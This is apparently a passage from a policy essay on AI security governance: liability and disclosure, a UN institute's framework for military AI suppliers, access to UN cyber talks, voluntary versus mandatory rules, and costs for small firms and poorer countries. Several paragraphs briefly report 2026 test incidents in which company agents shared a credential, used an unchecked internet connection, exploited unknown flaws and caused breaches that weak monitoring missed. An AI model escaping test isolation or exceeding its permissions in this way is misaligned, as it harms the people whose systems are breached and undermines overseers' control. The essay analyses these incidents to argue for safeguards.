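Liability can also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their 2026 test incidents, which a victim's lawyer could use against them. If liability becomes much stricter, companies may publish less. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by lowering fines for companies that report promptly and completely.

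### Military suppliers and the UN's closed door

UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* would give military suppliers some of the practical guidance that the General Assembly's resolution lacks. The institute is developing voluntary principles and practical guidelines with the UN's human rights office. These are meant to build on international law and existing work such as the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

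UNIDIR argues that companies' decisions on design, data, testing and maintenance affect how reliable a military system is and how much harm it may do. Contributors to its text include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others asked to stay unnamed, which makes it harder to judge whose interests shaped the text. Contributing doesn't imply endorsement or create any commitments.

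The framework is likely to matter most through procurement. UNIDIR also wants to show governments clearly what responsible buying looks like, and a defence ministry could copy a guideline into a contract, where it would bind the supplier. This would work only if the guidelines were specific enough to test.

Companies have far less access to the UN's cyber talks. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, 14 accredited organisations asked to speak and got four minutes each. A youth representative objected that states had blocked more than 60 others without giving reasons, according to the United Nations' automated transcript. A speaker from IMQ Intuity, an Italian company that runs realistic attack simulations, said that cyber risk rarely comes from a single vulnerability and more often from the way technology, people and suppliers interact. More testimony of this kind could help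 diplomats who negotiate over supply chains.

Keeping companies out of the negotiations is defensible because they would have an interest in weak rules. Excluding technical bodies such as FIRST is harder to defend. FIRST is an association of 874 incident response teams in 118 countries, but it has to rely on the same few minutes as companies.

### Voluntary, mandatory, or the basics first

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that companies can try different approaches and spend their money on security instead of on minimising legal risk. A pledge can also apply in several countries with different laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Semafor's columnist adds that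 nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and compares AI today with aviation in the 1920s, when the knowledge behind current aviation rules did not exist.

This view has prevailed in Washington so far. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of the June order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

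The argument for mandatory rules is that a pledge gives companies that score zero no reason to change, and puts careful companies at a disadvantage because they bear costs that their rivals avoid. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government bodies define hazard levels for AI and require safeguards for each level, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and firms that hide known risks would face penalties. The proposal allows six months for publishing the levels, which looks optimistic given that European experts needed almost five years to bring one AI security draft to a vote.

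Some developers also want binding rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors and give OpenAI's customers some of the responsibility. Neither effect makes the proposal wrong, and customers who give an agent too many permissions do contribute to security problems.

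The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions when they tested frontier models in 2026 and, because they monitored the tests poorly, did not notice most of the resulting breaches until much later (McKinney and Python, 2026, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*). Long-established practices would probably have prevented these incidents. Two months earlier, in *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) had named stronger sandboxing and monitoring as examples of such practices, and advised lawmakers to focus on demonstrated risks and gaps in existing law.

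The published accounts largely support the EFF. One company's agents shared a credential, and the other company had not checked an open internet connection. Fixing either problem would not have required new science.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and conventional practice does not fully solve prompt injection. Second, conventional practice is less well tested than its reputation suggests. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) examined a widely used list of security controls and found that most of the case studies supporting it were marketing material. It called for independent scientific evaluation.

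The companies knew about sandboxes and monitoring before 2026 and still fell short, so another guideline is unlikely to change much. The EFF's evidence is better read as advice on what a law should require first than as a case against regulation. Such a law would require developers to check the isolation before each risky test, watch the test while it runs, and tell the victims. These duties would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and regulators could enforce them without first deciding how dangerous a model is.

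### What small firms and poorer countries can afford

The developer of the invoice agent earns €2 million a year. In about three weeks, one engineer could probably write its threat model, restrict the agent's permissions, fix its library versions, sign its model files and set up an address for flaw reports. At €500 a day, this would cost €7,500, less than 0.4% of revenue. The developer doesn't need RAND's protections for weights, because its base model is public.

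Outside checks are harder to afford. An audit that costs €50,000 would take 2.5% of this developer's revenue, but only 0.0025% of the revenue of a company that earns €2 billion. A uniform audit requirement would therefore favour large developers. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the requirement on the harm a system could do, so that small companies are exempt if their products are harmless but not if, for example, their agents control a water supply. Small developers with similar products could also share a set of test attacks, as long as each developer runs them on its own system.

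Poorer countries have few specialists and little bargaining power over foreign suppliers, but they can use other countries' work. EN 304 223 is free to download, and a ministry in Nairobi can ask a supplier for the test report it prepared for European customers. Sending the report costs the supplier almost nothing. The ministry needs only one or two people who can tell whether the report covers the version on offer and the permissions the system will have in Kenya.

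Money for training remains scarce. In the plenary, Robert Collett of the consultancy Developing Capacity asked the Global Mechanism to start with quick wins by matching countries with projects and funders, and then to increase the resources available. The need is considerable, since FIRST has teams in 118 countries and at least 75 UN members have no team in the association, although some of these have teams that haven't joined.

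Basic security is a better place to start than the most expensive technology. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should follow existing security advice, such as patching their applications. Auditors had criticised Australian agencies on this before, so even a rich country finds the basics difficult. But a country with five specialists can start on patches and permissions this year, even if it can't yet afford to test a model.
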